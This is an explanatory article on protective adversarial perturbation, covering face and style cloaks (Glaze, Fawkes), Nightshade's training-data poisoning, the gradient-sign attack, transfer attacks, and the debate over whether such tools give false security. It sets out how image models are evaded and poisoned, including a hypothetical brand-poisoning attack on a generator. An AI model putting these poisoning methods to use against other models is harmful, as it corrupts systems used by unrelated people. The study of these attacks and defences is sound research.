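# Adversarial Perturbation as a Public Defense Against AI Systems

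## How small changes to an image mislead an AI system

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, computed so that an AI system misreads it while people see little or no difference. Computer scientists have mostly studied such changes as a security problem, since a criminal could use one to get past a face scanner or a malware filter. A smaller body of work uses the technique as a defense against AI systems. People alter a photograph, painting, jacket or vehicle before an AI system processes it, hoping that the system will then fail to identify a face, copy a style, edit a picture or find a target. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this work, counts five research communities that arrived at the idea largely independently.

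Illustrators are among the keenest users. In Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art. Here’s How It Works*, Mignon Zakuga, who makes book covers and video-game art, described would-be clients dropping off her waiting list and using AI-generated pictures instead, often ones that resembled her own dark, ethereal style. For an illustrator in that position, posting a portfolio is an awkward decision. Commissions come from people who have seen the work online, and anything online can become training material for the next imitation. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, surveyed 1,207 people, nearly all of them artists. More than 95% of the artists posted their work online, and 53% of those who did expected to cut back or had already done so. Of that group, 55% thought a smaller online presence would significantly hurt their careers. (Professional artists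 passed the questionnaire round their own networks, so the figures probably lean towards people who were already worried.)

Before posting a piece, Zakuga runs it through two programs, Nightshade and Glaze, which alter the pixels slightly. The result is a cloak, a small perturbation added to a photo or artwork before publication to hinder recognition or copying. Cloaks and works altered to spoil a model's training are both protective attacks, because they use an attacker's method to shield someone. Cloaking one image can take Zakuga hours. It also does not protect pictures that a company has already collected, which matters a good deal for anyone with a long public career. The journalist Tom May (2026), in *Now AI isn't just faking art, it's faking artists' signatures as well*, reported that ChatGPT had been putting real cartoonists' names on imitation New Yorker cartoons, including one with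 Brendan Loper's signature in the corner.

### Images as points in feature space

To a computer, a picture is a list of numbers. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 of them, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue brightness value. Comparing two pictures value by value works badly, because a photograph of someone who has moved a step to the left differs from the earlier one almost everywhere. A neural network therefore passes the image through many layers of weighted sums and simple cut-offs to produce another, usually much shorter, list of numbers that summarises what matters for the task. These numbers are the image's features, and the part of the network that produces them is the feature extractor. The features can be treated as coordinates, so that each image is a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, called the feature space. Training arranges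 this space so that similar images lie close together.

A face recogniser uses this arrangement directly. It computes the point for a new photo, finds the nearest stored point, and returns that person's name if the two points are close enough. If the new photo's point is moved far enough, the recogniser returns the wrong name or none.

Whether two images count as similar depends on the AI system's task. A face recogniser only has to tell people apart, so its features hold mostly information about identity. An image generator has to rebuild the whole picture, so its features also keep the objects, their positions, the colours and the style. Shan and colleagues found that this makes a generator's features much harder to shift by a given amount. Fawkes and LowKey, two cloaking tools for face photos, did poorly against style copying even with clearly visible cloaks.

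All these tools exploit the fact that distance in feature space only roughly matches how different images look to people. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that researchers had been using distance in feature space as a stand-in for visual difference, although a model may assign two images that no person could tell apart to completely different classes.

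### Computing the perturbation

Finding a perturbation is an optimisation problem: make the model as wrong as possible without changing the picture too much. In the notation of Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, lightly adapted, it reads

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_{\infty}\le\epsilon .$$

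Here $x$ is the original image and $\delta$ is the perturbation, a list of small positive and negative numbers with one entry for each pixel value. The model is $f$, so $f(x+\delta)$ is its output for the altered image, and $y$ is the correct answer. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is a number that grows as the output gets further from $y$. The norm $\|\delta\|_{\infty}$ is the size of the largest change to any one pixel value, and $\epsilon$ is the limit that the person making the perturbation sets on it.

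Training a model and attacking it use the same machinery. During training, an algorithm holds the images fixed and adjusts the model's weights to bring the loss down. An attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image to push the loss up. The guide in both cases is the gradient, which gives, for each adjustable number, how fast the loss would rise if that number went up a little. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step:

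$$\delta=\epsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x}\,\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)\big).$$

The term $\nabla_{x}\mathcal{L}$ is the list of gradients, one per pixel value, and "sign" keeps only whether each is positive or negative. Every value moves by the full $\epsilon$, in whichever direction increases the model's error. Later methods take many smaller steps, recompute the gradient after each one, and trim back any value that has changed by more than $\epsilon$ in total.

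This formula needs a correct answer for the model to miss, and an image generator has no such thing. For generators, and often for face recognisers too, protectors aim at the features instead:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \big\|\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x)\big\|_{2}\quad\text{subject to the same limit,}$$

where $\Phi$ is the feature extractor and the double bars with the subscript 2 measure straight-line distance in feature space. One can also choose a destination, some other image $x_T$, and make the distance from $\Phi(x+\delta)$ to $\Phi(x_T)$ as small as possible. Glaze takes this second route. It also swaps the per-pixel limit for a measure that estimates how different two pictures look to a person, which is closer to what an artist cares about.

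### Why changes too small to see add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained why an AI system's output can change even when no pixel changes visibly. They used a simple model that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results.

A simple AI system might score a grey image by multiplying each pixel's brightness, from 0 to 1, by a weight and adding the results, with a score above zero meaning "match". Suppose the image has 10,000 pixels and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Darkening the pixels with positive weights by 0.01 and brightening those with negative weights by the same amount lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per pixel, or 1.0 in total. An image that scored +0.5 now scores −0.5, so the system no longer reports a match. A shift of 0.01 is about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, which is too small to notice but large enough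 to survive saving the file.

In general, the score moves by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of pixel values. The limit on visible change, $\epsilon$, is the same for any image size, but the total effect grows with $n$. With weights of the same size, changing the 786,432 values of the colour image above would move the score by almost 79.

Random noise affects the score far less. If each pixel in the example moved up or down by 0.01 at random, the contributions would mostly cancel, and the score would typically shift by about 0.01, a hundredth of the shift from the computed change. Camera grain therefore rarely confuses a recogniser, even one that a well-chosen pattern of the same strength fools.

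Goodfellow and colleagues used the one-step method to raise the error rate of a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. Each pixel could change by a quarter of its full range, which is plainly visible, but people could still read the digits easily. In a colour photograph, changing pixels by about the smallest step the image file can store altered the answer of GoogLeNet, a deep network.

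They also argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they too behave almost linearly, but this part of the account has held up less well. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of their input space and bend at the boundaries between them. If near-linearity were the whole explanation, an image and its altered version should be in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they are in different regions, and that a network bends markedly more along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The sum above shows how thousands of tiny changes can combine, and it is still the best first intuition, but it does not fully explain deep networks. Another possible explanation is that models rely on patterns that predict the right answer but that human vision ignores. The gradient method works whichever explanation is right.

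### Evasion and data poisoning

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides attacks by the stage at which they happen. Evasion alters the input to a finished model so that the model makes a mistake. Someone who walks past a camera in specially printed glasses is attempting this. Data poisoning alters the data a model will be trained on so that it learns something wrong. An artist might try this by posting altered drawings, expecting a company to scrape them for its next model.

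Evasion leaves the model unchanged, so the error occurs only when the model processes the altered input. Poisoning changes the model's weights, so errors can appear months later in response to ordinary requests, including those from people who have no dispute with the artist. Nightshade is designed to cause this kind of lasting damage. Glaze also works through training, but it targets only models being adapted to copy a particular artist. Tools that block photo editing use evasion, because the editing model is already trained and the perturbation only has to spoil its edit of a single picture.

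Neither kind of attack strictly needs mathematical optimisation. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages. Researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The fraudsters relied on cropping, masking and blurring. Optimisation is useful when the image must still look right to people, as images in a portfolio must.

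### Attacking a model that nobody can inspect

Computing a gradient requires the model's weights. Security researchers call an attack with full knowledge of the model "white-box" and one with little or no knowledge "black-box". An attacker can work against a black-box model by sending it trial images and observing its outputs, but this is of little use to an illustrator whose work may be processed by a model that does not exist yet. People protecting images therefore usually rely on transfer, which means computing the perturbation on a surrogate, a model whose weights are public, and counting on it to work on other models too. It often does, apparently because models that learn the same task form overlapping boundaries between classes.

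Wang and colleagues measured how often perturbations computed on one model also fool others. They ran dozens of attacks on 1,000 photographs, computing the perturbations on a widely used network called ResNet-50 and allowing each pixel value to change by up to about 6% of the full range. A basic many-step attack fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of the images. The same altered images fooled VGG-16, an older network of the same broad family, 36.5% of the time, and a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, 7.5% of the time. A cruder one-step attack fooled ResNet-50 on only 49.2% of the images but did better on the other two models, fooling VGG-16 on 54.6% and the transformer on 11.9%. Fitting a perturbation closely to one model seems to make it depend on that model's peculiarities. Newer methods are designed to avoid this, and one of the strongest in the comparison fooled VGG-16 on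 84.6% of the images and the transformer on 46.3%.

Those figures are averages, and a person with one photograph wants to know whether the protection will work on it. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Katzir and Elovici, which found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a given example will transfer to an unseen model. Tools against photo editing face the same difficulty. According to *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026), protections fitted to one surrogate model often weaken on a different editing system.

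Images are easier to protect because AI systems share parts. When Shan and colleagues designed Glaze, a large majority of style copiers used the open-source generator Stable Diffusion, so an artist could compute a cloak on the same feature extractor that the copier would use. Shan and colleagues first assumed that the artist and the copier used the same extractor, then relaxed that assumption in later tests. A cloak's strength therefore depends partly on which systems copiers use.

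### Inside an image generator

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, introduced to make image generation cheaper. An encoder $\mathcal{E}$ first compresses an image $x$ into a much smaller grid of numbers, the latent $z=\mathcal{E}(x)$. At a reduction factor of 8, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. During training, the system adds random noise to the latent, and a second network learns to predict what noise went in, by minimising

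$$\big\|\,\eta-\eta_{\theta}(z_t,\,t,\,c)\,\big\|^{2},$$

where $\eta$ is the noise, $z_t$ is the latent after $t$ steps' worth of noise, $c$ is the text description and $\eta_\theta$ is the network's guess. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step, with the text steering each prediction. A decoder $\mathcal{D}$ then turns the clean latent back into pixels. To edit an existing picture, a common method adds noise to that picture's latent and denoises it again under a new description.

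Many protections attack the encoder, because every later step works from the latent it produces. If the perturbation moves $\mathcal{E}(x)$ to the wrong place, the editing or training that follows starts from an inaccurate representation of the image. But Rombach and colleagues built the encoder to discard detail that people cannot perceive, which is the kind of detail a cloak is meant to consist of. The protector therefore needs changes that people don't notice but the encoder preserves. This requirement probably helps to explain why generators resist perturbation better than recognisers do.

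Style mimicry, making a model produce new images in a particular artist's style, usually depends on fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a small set of new examples. Shan and colleagues report that as few as 20 pieces suffice and that the process took under 20 minutes on a cheap consumer graphics card. The model can already generate images, and fine-tuning links the artist's name to a region of feature space. A style cloak is meant to link the name to the wrong region.

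### The kinds of protection

Protections differ in what happens to the image between its alteration and the moment the protection has to work, and in whether the owner gets a second try. Zhang and colleagues include the first factor in their general formula, which requires the unwanted system to fail on $g(\tilde{x})$. Here $\tilde{x}$ is the protected image and $g$ is anything that happens to it after release, from a website's routine compression to purification, which is processing that weakens or removes the perturbation. The other side has a second-mover advantage because it can wait for better methods, while the owner cannot recompute the perturbation in copies that others already hold.

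A pattern on a physical object avoids that problem because its owner can replace it, but it has to work through a camera. Sharif and colleagues misled face recognisers with printed eyeglass frames, and Eykholt and colleagues misled a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers. Unlike changes to an image file on a website, such patterns have to work at different distances and angles and in different lighting, and they are usually easy to see.

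| Protection | What the owner alters | System it targets | When the perturbation must work | Can the owner change it later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face cloak | A photo, before upload | A face recognition service | When the service stores the photo or compares it with others | Not in copies that others hold |
| Style cloak | An artwork, before upload | An image generator that a copier fine-tunes | During fine-tuning, perhaps years later | Not in copies that others hold |
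| Editing safeguard | A photo, before upload | A finished image editor or generator | Each time someone tries to edit the photo | Not in copies that others hold |
| Poisoned works | Images released for scrapers to find | A model still in training, or a future one | During training, with effects that appear in later use | Not in collected copies, though the owner can release more |
| Clothing, glasses and car patterns | A physical surface | Camera software that detects or identifies people and vehicles | While the camera is watching, at any distance, angle or light | Yes, with a new pattern |
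| Military camouflage | The surface of a vehicle or other equipment | Automatic target recognition | While a sensor is observing, often from far away | Yes, by repainting or re-covering |

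## The case for attacking AI systems to protect people

In four of the six rows of that table, the owner cannot redo the protection on copies that other people already hold. The people who build such tools know this and build them anyway. Some defend the choice on practical grounds, arguing that a protection can still help working artists even if it can be beaten. Others, a loose group of lawyers, computer scientists and privacy scholars, start from the position of people subject to AI systems they never agreed to.

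### Protection that will eventually break

The practical case comes mainly from Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng's laboratory at the University of Chicago. Its first tool of this kind was Fawkes, the face cloak. According to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025), the lab moved into art because of Kim Van Deun, a Belgian fantasy illustrator who had found Fawkes while looking for a way to protect photos of herself. In 2022 she emailed the lab to ask whether it would also work on her paintings. It wouldn't, but she told the researchers about an online meeting where artists were discussing image generators. Karla Ortiz, the host, told Zhao she would love a tool that produced bananas whenever someone used her name as a prompt. The lab released Glaze in March 2023, four months after the meeting, and Nightshade in early 2024.

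Other researchers soon found ways round Glaze. In 2024 Hönig, Rando, Carlini and Tramèr showed the team a method that weakened it considerably. The team thanked them, patched the program and published a reply on the Glaze website. The reply argued that imperfect protection is better than none, which the team took its critics to be denying. Spam filters, firewalls and virus scanners all fail sometimes, it said, and people are still better off with them. Artists are losing work now, so the team thinks a tool that works for a year or two is worth having. If someone breaks it later, artists can update it and treat their pictures again. On the Glaze home page the team calls the program a first step, "not a permanent solution", while legal and regulatory efforts catch up. Besides lost commissions, the page describes poor imitations that circulate with the artist's name still attached, and says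 art teachers have told the team about plummeting enrolment.

The comparison with spam filters suits new work better than old, since an update can't protect copies already saved. Critics add that a beatable tool may tempt artists to post work they would otherwise have kept back. Still, a cloak can help without defeating everyone. The team says home users who fine-tune a public model do much of the style mimicry, and a hobbyist whose model trains badly may move on to another artist. The team also keeps Glaze's code closed to hinder adaptive attackers, who know the protection and choose methods to defeat it.

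### Putting a price on scraping

Nightshade is meant to change how companies behave. Capacity Media's *University of Chicago researchers unleash AI poison* quotes a post in which the team complained that owners of images had only two ways to keep them out of a model, opt-out lists and do-not-scrape directives. Both depend on the company's goodwill. In its launch statement, which appears in *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art Into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines* (2024), the team said it aimed to add a small cost to each picture used without permission, until licensing becomes a viable alternative. It denied wanting to break models. Zhao gave much the same account in Axios's *"Poison pill" could sabotage AI trained with unlicensed images* (2023), and conceded that a cat-and-mouse game would probably follow.

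The incentive is easy to write down. Leaving aside lawsuits, a firm does better to license a picture at price $\ell$ when

$$\ell < f + qD,$$

where $f$ is the cost of checking one scraped picture for poison, $q$ is the chance that a scraped picture is poisoned and passes the check, and $D$ is the damage such a picture does to the model. Suppose a check costs a tenth of a cent and a licence costs a dollar. Checking a billion pictures then costs a million dollars, and licensing them costs a billion. The cost of checking alone will never close a gap of that size, so the pressure has to come from $qD$, from poison that gets through and does real damage.

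Shawn Shan, who led the work on Nightshade as a doctoral student, told Keegan (2023) in *Meet Nightshade* that "we also win" if firms detect the altered pictures and filter them out, because the artists never wanted those pictures in the training set. That holds as long as firms discard them. A firm that can remove the changes can still train on the pictures, and in 2025 the University of Cambridge announced LightShed, a method that both detects and removes Nightshade's changes.

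Some companies were already advertising image generators trained only on licensed pictures before Nightshade was released. Shan himself attributed much of the industry's new caution to lawsuits. Licensing deals are therefore weak evidence that poisoning works as a deterrent, unless a company says poisoning was the reason.

### What artists expect of the tools

Demand for Glaze and Nightshade among artists is plainly large. Fu, writing for the university's computer science department, reported 3.75 million downloads of Glaze. By March 2025, Chicago magazine was reporting more than 5 million for Glaze and more than 2 million for Nightshade, and in mid-2025 the University of Cambridge put the combined total at almost nine million. These figures don't give the number of artists, because someone who installs every new version may be counted several times, while people who use WebGlaze, the browser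 version, may not be counted at all.

Users want different things from these tools. Autumn Beverly had taken her work offline after finding it in LAION, a huge public index of training images. In MIT Technology Review's *This new data poisoning tool lets artists fight back against generative AI* (2023), she said the tools had given her the confidence to post again. Eva Toorenent, an illustrator, hoped in the same article that Nightshade would make companies think twice, since "they have the possibility of destroying their entire model". Nightshade's makers had a much smaller aim, which was to add a small cost per picture. Van Deun also expects more from Nightshade than from Glaze.

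Artists have also been willing to accept lower picture quality in exchange for protection. When the team asked what strength of cloak they would accept, quite a few chose the highest, most visible level, according to UChicago CS's *UChicago Scientists Develop New Tool to Protect Artists from AI Mimicry*. It is less certain whether artists understand how long the protection will last. Brown Political Review's *Pick Your Poison* argues that they treat both programs as permanent, whereas the Chicago team thinks most of them know they are in a long contest. Neither provides survey evidence.

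### People who cannot refuse a system

The political case is older than image generators. Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum set out its main idea in 2011, in *Vernacular Resistance to Data Collection and Analysis*. Handing over data is voluntary in theory, but they argued that refusing is rarely practical because so many ordinary transactions require data. In *The Fantasy of Opting Out*, they write that a city-dweller who refused would lose access to credit and insurance, pay more for groceries, and live far from where the jobs are.

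Brunton and Nissenbaum's remedy is obfuscation, which means adding false but plausible signals to the true one to make the combined data harder to use. The browser extension AdNauseam, for example, clicks every advertisement on a page so that a profiler cannot tell which ones interested the user. They illustrate the tactic with an orb-weaving spider that fills its web with rough decoys of itself. The decoys wouldn't fool a wasp for long, but they give the spider a second or two to escape.

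A cloak works differently, since it moves the true signal instead of surrounding it with false ones. Brunton and Nissenbaum's point about time still applies, because uses of adversarial perturbation differ in how long the protection must last. Someone walking past a camera at a demonstration may need only a few minutes of confusion, while an illustrator's portfolio stays online for decades. Brunton and Nissenbaum also see some worth in the "mere gesture" of refusal, which doesn't depend on fooling anyone. Reviewers have been less enthusiastic. *Privacy's Trust Gap* ranks obfuscation as second-best at most, behind rules and design that make data processing safe to begin with. *Hiding in Plain Sight*, in Issues in Science and Technology, finds that the pair overstate the need for obfuscation and understate its drawbacks, but grants that people with little power can use it.

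In *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) applied this line of thought to attacks on AI. Their example is face recognition, which employers, landlords and police usually deploy on people who have less power than they do. Opting out can be absurd. At the time, Clearview AI, a company that had scraped the web for faces, asked anyone who wanted to leave its database to send in a picture of their government ID. Security researchers call anyone who interferes with such a system an attacker, but Albert and colleagues point out that a face recogniser cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber. When the US defence research agency DARPA announced a programme to make machine learning "incapable of being deceived", Albert and colleagues asked who would be prevented from deceiving it.

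Proponents name three kinds of attack that can serve the public. Perturbing photographs of a protest lets a photographer publish them without exposing the protesters to automatic identification. Membership inference, which tests whether a given record was in a model's training data, could help someone discover that a face database contains their picture and sue the company. Extracting a lender's model may be one of the few ways for outsiders to check whether it uses race or gender. Hardening a model against attack prevents these uses as well as criminal ones.

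Albert and colleagues also imagine how the contest might escalate. Protesters wear masks, and the state buys software that recognises partly covered faces. The protesters turn to adversarial clothing and then to printed glasses, and the state eventually switches to identifying people by their irises or their walk. Albert and colleagues conclude that vendors should refuse to help clients harden systems against people whose rights are at risk. But the story can also count against evasion, because each successful disguise leads the state to adopt a more intrusive method. Which reading is right depends on whether the state would have bought gait recognition anyway, which a hypothetical example cannot settle.

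Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018), in *POTs*, gave the political case its most technical form. A protective optimization technology, or POT, is a tool with which people whom a system harms change what it takes in, without needing the provider's cooperation. Lightly adapted, the design problem is

$$\min_{x'}\;\big\{\,C(x\to x'),\;-B(\theta^{*})\,\big\}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^{*}=\arg\max_{\theta}\,U(x',\theta).$$

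The provider chooses the settings $\theta$ that maximize its gain $U$. Knowing this, people outside the provider change the inputs $x$ to $x'$ in a way that takes little effort or expense ($C$) and leaves them better off ($B$) after the provider adjusts. Examples include people wearing printed glasses to evade face recognition and Uber drivers switching off the app together to raise fares.

One of the two cases Kulynych and colleagues worked through was Leonia, a small New Jersey town that filled with cars at rush hour because the navigation app Waze sent drivers through it to avoid a congested highway. They used a model of the town's 661 road segments to compute which streets to slow down so that the detour stopped saving time. Without changes, Waze sent traffic through the town once the highway stretch took longer than 4 minutes. Slowing the chosen streets by up to 25% raised that threshold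 to 5.1 minutes. The researchers acknowledge that the cars would probably go through another town instead.

Their second case is a form of data poisoning. They simulated a bank that trained its lending model on 800 past loans and a group of volunteers who took out and repaid 10 carefully chosen loans. After retraining, the bank wrongly refused 9 fewer applicants from a group with little money in their accounts, or 7 fewer when unrelated new loans entered the data too. It also approved more people who could not repay. The simulation assumed that the volunteers had the bank's training data, so it shows that the attack is possible but not that it is practical today.

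Kulynych and colleagues concede that if many parties deploy such tools against one another, those with the most knowledge and money will probably deploy the best ones. The same worry applies to Nightshade. The Nightshade paper describes how a carmaker could poison a generator so that requests for luxury cars return its own brand. When Keegan asked Shan about this use, Shan replied that some collateral damage was worth it to give artists a way to fight back.

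### What specialists in attacks wrote about their own field

In *Adversarial for Good?*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021) blamed the field's values for how few specialists had worked on attacks that protect people. Their evidence came from the "broader impact" statements that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required in 2020, in which authors described how their work might affect society. They searched 1,918 paper titles for keywords and checked the results by hand, which left 91 papers about attacks and defences, 88 of them with a statement.

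Robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone alters its inputs to mislead it. The coders found that 62 of the 88 statements treated robustness as good in itself and 11 did the opposite. They couldn't tell for the other 15. Of the 46 statements that took a clear position on attackers, 38 cast attackers as bad and defenders as good, and 8 rejected that view. The other 42 took no clear position.

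This is decent evidence of how researchers in the field write about their work, but weaker evidence of what they believed. Even when a conference told them to think about harm, few mentioned that a more robust system might also be a more robust tool for surveillance. But the coders judged that 58 of the statements mainly restated the paper's conclusions, which suggests that many authors were just meeting a requirement. "Robust" was one of the search terms, so the sample inevitably included many papers that aimed only at robustness. The four coders were also the study's authors, and three of them had already co-written one of the two papers just discussed. At least two people read each statement and they settled disagreements by discussion, but they don't report how often they initially disagreed. Counting statements also can't show that these values kept anyone from building protective tools.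 Military funding, which 32 of the 91 papers had, might explain as much. The statements also date from before image generators gave artists a reason to want protective tools.

### The argument from lack of consent

Both the practical and the political case rest on an argument that their holders seldom set out in full. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Companies and governments use people's images in AI systems without their consent, and this harms them or puts them at risk.
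2. These people have no workable way to refuse.
3. People who cannot refuse a harmful use of their images may resist it by altering those images, if this is likely to help them and does no disproportionate harm to others.
4. Protective attacks are likely to help, and do no disproportionate harm to others.
5. Therefore people may use protective attacks, and researchers may build them.

The first premise is disputable for art, because painters have always learned from one another's pictures without asking, and copyright covers particular works, not styles. But the case for cloaking hardly depends on that premise, because even if a company is free to collect any picture it finds online, the artist has no duty to supply one that is useful for training.

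Whether the second premise holds varies by case, and the recent evidence is mixed. *ArtStation Has New Owners* (Plunkett, 2026) reported in September that the portfolio site's new owners had made protection against AI training the default. Such a default helps only if scrapers respect it. Photographer Zhang Jingna's rival platform, Cara, already carried tags forbidding AI use, but scrapers still targeted it three times in August, according to *Singapore photographer fights AI art scraping threats* (Nanda, 2026).

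The fourth premise is the weakest. It concerns how well particular tools work, so it has to hold for each tool separately. For cloaks, the benefit is the doubtful part. Even a useless cloak does little harm to anyone else, so an artist can justifiably use one, if only as a gesture. For poisoned works, the harm to others matters more, because a damaged model works badly for all its users. Researchers who distribute a tool need firmer evidence than an artist who uses one, because people who download it will decide what to post based partly on what they have read about it.

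## The case that protective tools give false security

The sharpest criticism of cloaking tools is that they can lead people to post images they would otherwise have kept offline. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) argues that some privacy-conscious people may now post photos because they trust a face cloak, and that if it fails they have less privacy than before. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) makes the same case about style cloaks. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr worked on both papers, which conclude that the tools give users "a false sense of security".

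The two teams broke existing tools, but they expect future tools to have the same problem, because it comes from the order in which the two sides act.

### The collector moves last

Suppose a woman posts a cloaked photo of herself, and a face recognition company saves a copy within days. She can delete the photo or cloak it again with a newer tool, but neither changes the company's copy. The company can keep that copy for years and try each new recogniser on it.

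Earlier researchers had treated this as a single exchange, in which the user perturbs pictures, the company trains a model, and one of them wins. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues redefined it as a game with many rounds. In each round, users upload new pictures perturbed with their current tool, and the company adds them to its collection. Both sides can change their methods between rounds, but a user's new method protects only new pictures, while the company can apply its new method to the whole collection. If in round 10 the company finds a training method that resists the cloaks from the first eight rounds, it can train on those pictures and ignore the later ones. This works as long as people's faces stay recognisable, and a model trained on photos of someone at 20 can still recognise that person at 30.

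The two sides therefore face very different tests. Let $f_1, f_2, \dots$ be the models that the company could train on her cloaked photos over the years, $x$ a new, unaltered photo of her, and $y$ her name. She is safe only if

$$f_t(x)\neq y \quad\text{for every } t,$$

while the company needs just one $t$ for which $f_t(x)=y$. If each new model had a one-in-ten chance of recognising her despite the cloak, independently of the others, the cloak would survive twenty models with a probability of $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. Real models resemble one another, so the decline is probably slower than that, but the probability can only fall.

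A company can defeat face cloaks just by waiting for better recognition models, even if it doesn't know the cloaks exist. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found in tests that recognition models that appeared within a year of two popular cloaks already resisted them. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models* (2026), a study of how to remove such protections, predicts a similar problem for protected images in general, because ordinary models that rework pictures keep improving.

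A company that doesn't want to wait can train against the tool. It can use any tool the public can, so it can cloak its own photos and teach a recogniser to treat the original and altered versions as the same person. Glaze's closed code doesn't prevent this, because the company needs only the tool's output. Hanna Foerster, who helped build the removal method LightShed, told Fast Company Middle East that the alterations look different from image to image, but "it's still the same process that is applied". Users can't do the same to the company, because they can't run its private model. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest one possible obstacle, a tool that adds a secret random element for each user, so that what a company learns from one person's cloaks doesn't help with another's. None of the tools they examined did this, and it wouldn't stop a company that waits.

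They conclude that face cloaking cannot become an arms race. A better cloak protects next month's photos, and the company can go on using last month's. The order of play is different for someone who wears printed glasses in front of a camera. The operator has already chosen a recogniser, and the wearer can adapt to it, so Radiya-Dixit and colleagues leave such evasion out of their argument. (An operator who stores the footage and runs a better recogniser on it later gets the advantage back.)

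Even a perfect face cloak would come too late for most adults, because they already have unaltered photos online and a company could use only pictures posted before the first cloaking tools came out. Artists are in a somewhat better position because styles change more than faces do. In the survey by Shan and colleagues, more than 81% of artists said their style had changed over their career, and half of those were less concerned about theft of their older styles. But time may matter less to a style copier, because Hönig and colleagues' most successful methods relied on techniques that existed before the cloaks. A copier could have used them on the day the cloaks were released.

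### Failures that users cannot see

A cloak has to work for every artist who relies on it, while a copier may need to find only a few for whom it fails. Hönig and colleagues found that protection varied widely among the ten artists they tested. A copier can also try several methods on the same artist and keep the best result. The average success rate is therefore a poor guide to how well an individual artist is protected. A tool that protected half its users would still be worth having for that half if they could tell that it worked for them.

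Artists can't tell whether a cloak works, at least with the existing tools. A cloaked picture looks much the same to its owner either way, and the copier trains a model out of sight. People eventually discover most security failures, as when a burglary shows that a lock was no good. But an artist may never see the imitations, or may see one and not know whether it came from cloaked work or from older, unprotected pieces. Experience therefore does little to correct too much trust in a cloak. An artist with the skills could fine-tune a model on her own cloaked pictures as a test, but the result would hold only for that model and training method.

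Cloaks also degrade the picture, even when they fail. This is probably the weakest of the critics' points, since more than 92% of the artists Shan and colleagues asked were willing to post work cloaked at the strength used in the main tests. Face cloaks carry a less obvious risk, because a company that can detect them knows who has tried to hide. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry that police might take an interest in those people.

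### What the critics want instead

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues want laws that restrict face recognition, and Hönig and colleagues hope for better non-technical protections for artists. Other researchers who have broken the tools, including Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) in *LightShed*, want people to keep building them. TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) says existing tools offer "only a false sense of protection", yet on the LightShed project page one of the researchers, Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, calls the work "a chance to co-evolve defenses". *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models* also calls for investment in stronger protections, although the argument about who moves last implies that these could help only new pictures.

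*Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall*, an ICLR Blogposts commentary on Radiya-Dixit's face recognition paper, accepts the paper's reasoning but still argues for a technical stopgap, because legislation is slow and varies by country. It also notes that the paper's reviewers were reluctant to accept such a final conclusion. The Chicago team offers Glaze as such a stopgap, and the Glaze home page cites the same paper on why Glaze may not last. The two sides disagree mainly about whether people are better off with a cloak in the meantime.

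### When a tool leaves its user worse off

That depends on how much more people post because of the tool. Take an artist who would post 20 works without protection but, reassured by a cloaking tool, posts 40. If the tool stops a share $e$ of copying, $40(1-e)$ of her works are exposed, compared with 20 if she had never heard of it. The tool makes her worse off when

$$40(1-e)>20,\quad\text{that is, when } e<0.5 .$$

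Suppose an artist posts 40 works instead of 20 because she trusts a protective tool. If the tool stops 70% of copying, 12 works are exposed, which is better than the 20 exposed without it. If it stops only 30%, 28 are exposed, and she is worse off. But if she would have posted 20 works either way, a tool that stops a fraction $e$ of copying leaves $20(1-e)$ exposed, so any $e$ above zero helps her.

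More generally, someone who would post $n$ works without the tool and posts $m$ with it breaks even if the tool stops a fraction $e=1-n/m$ of copying. Someone who goes from 20 works to 22 needs a tool that stops only about 9%. Someone who would have posted nothing needs a tool that never fails, and this is the person the critics have in mind. Autumn Beverly, who went back to posting because of the Chicago tools, comes close to this case, although some of her earlier pictures were already in a training index.

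The collector's advantage makes $e$ fall over time. Suppose a tool stops 90% of copying for two years and none after that. Over five years it stops 36% of copying, assuming that copiers are equally active throughout. The artist who doubled her output would end up worse off, even though the tool worked well when she chose to trust it.

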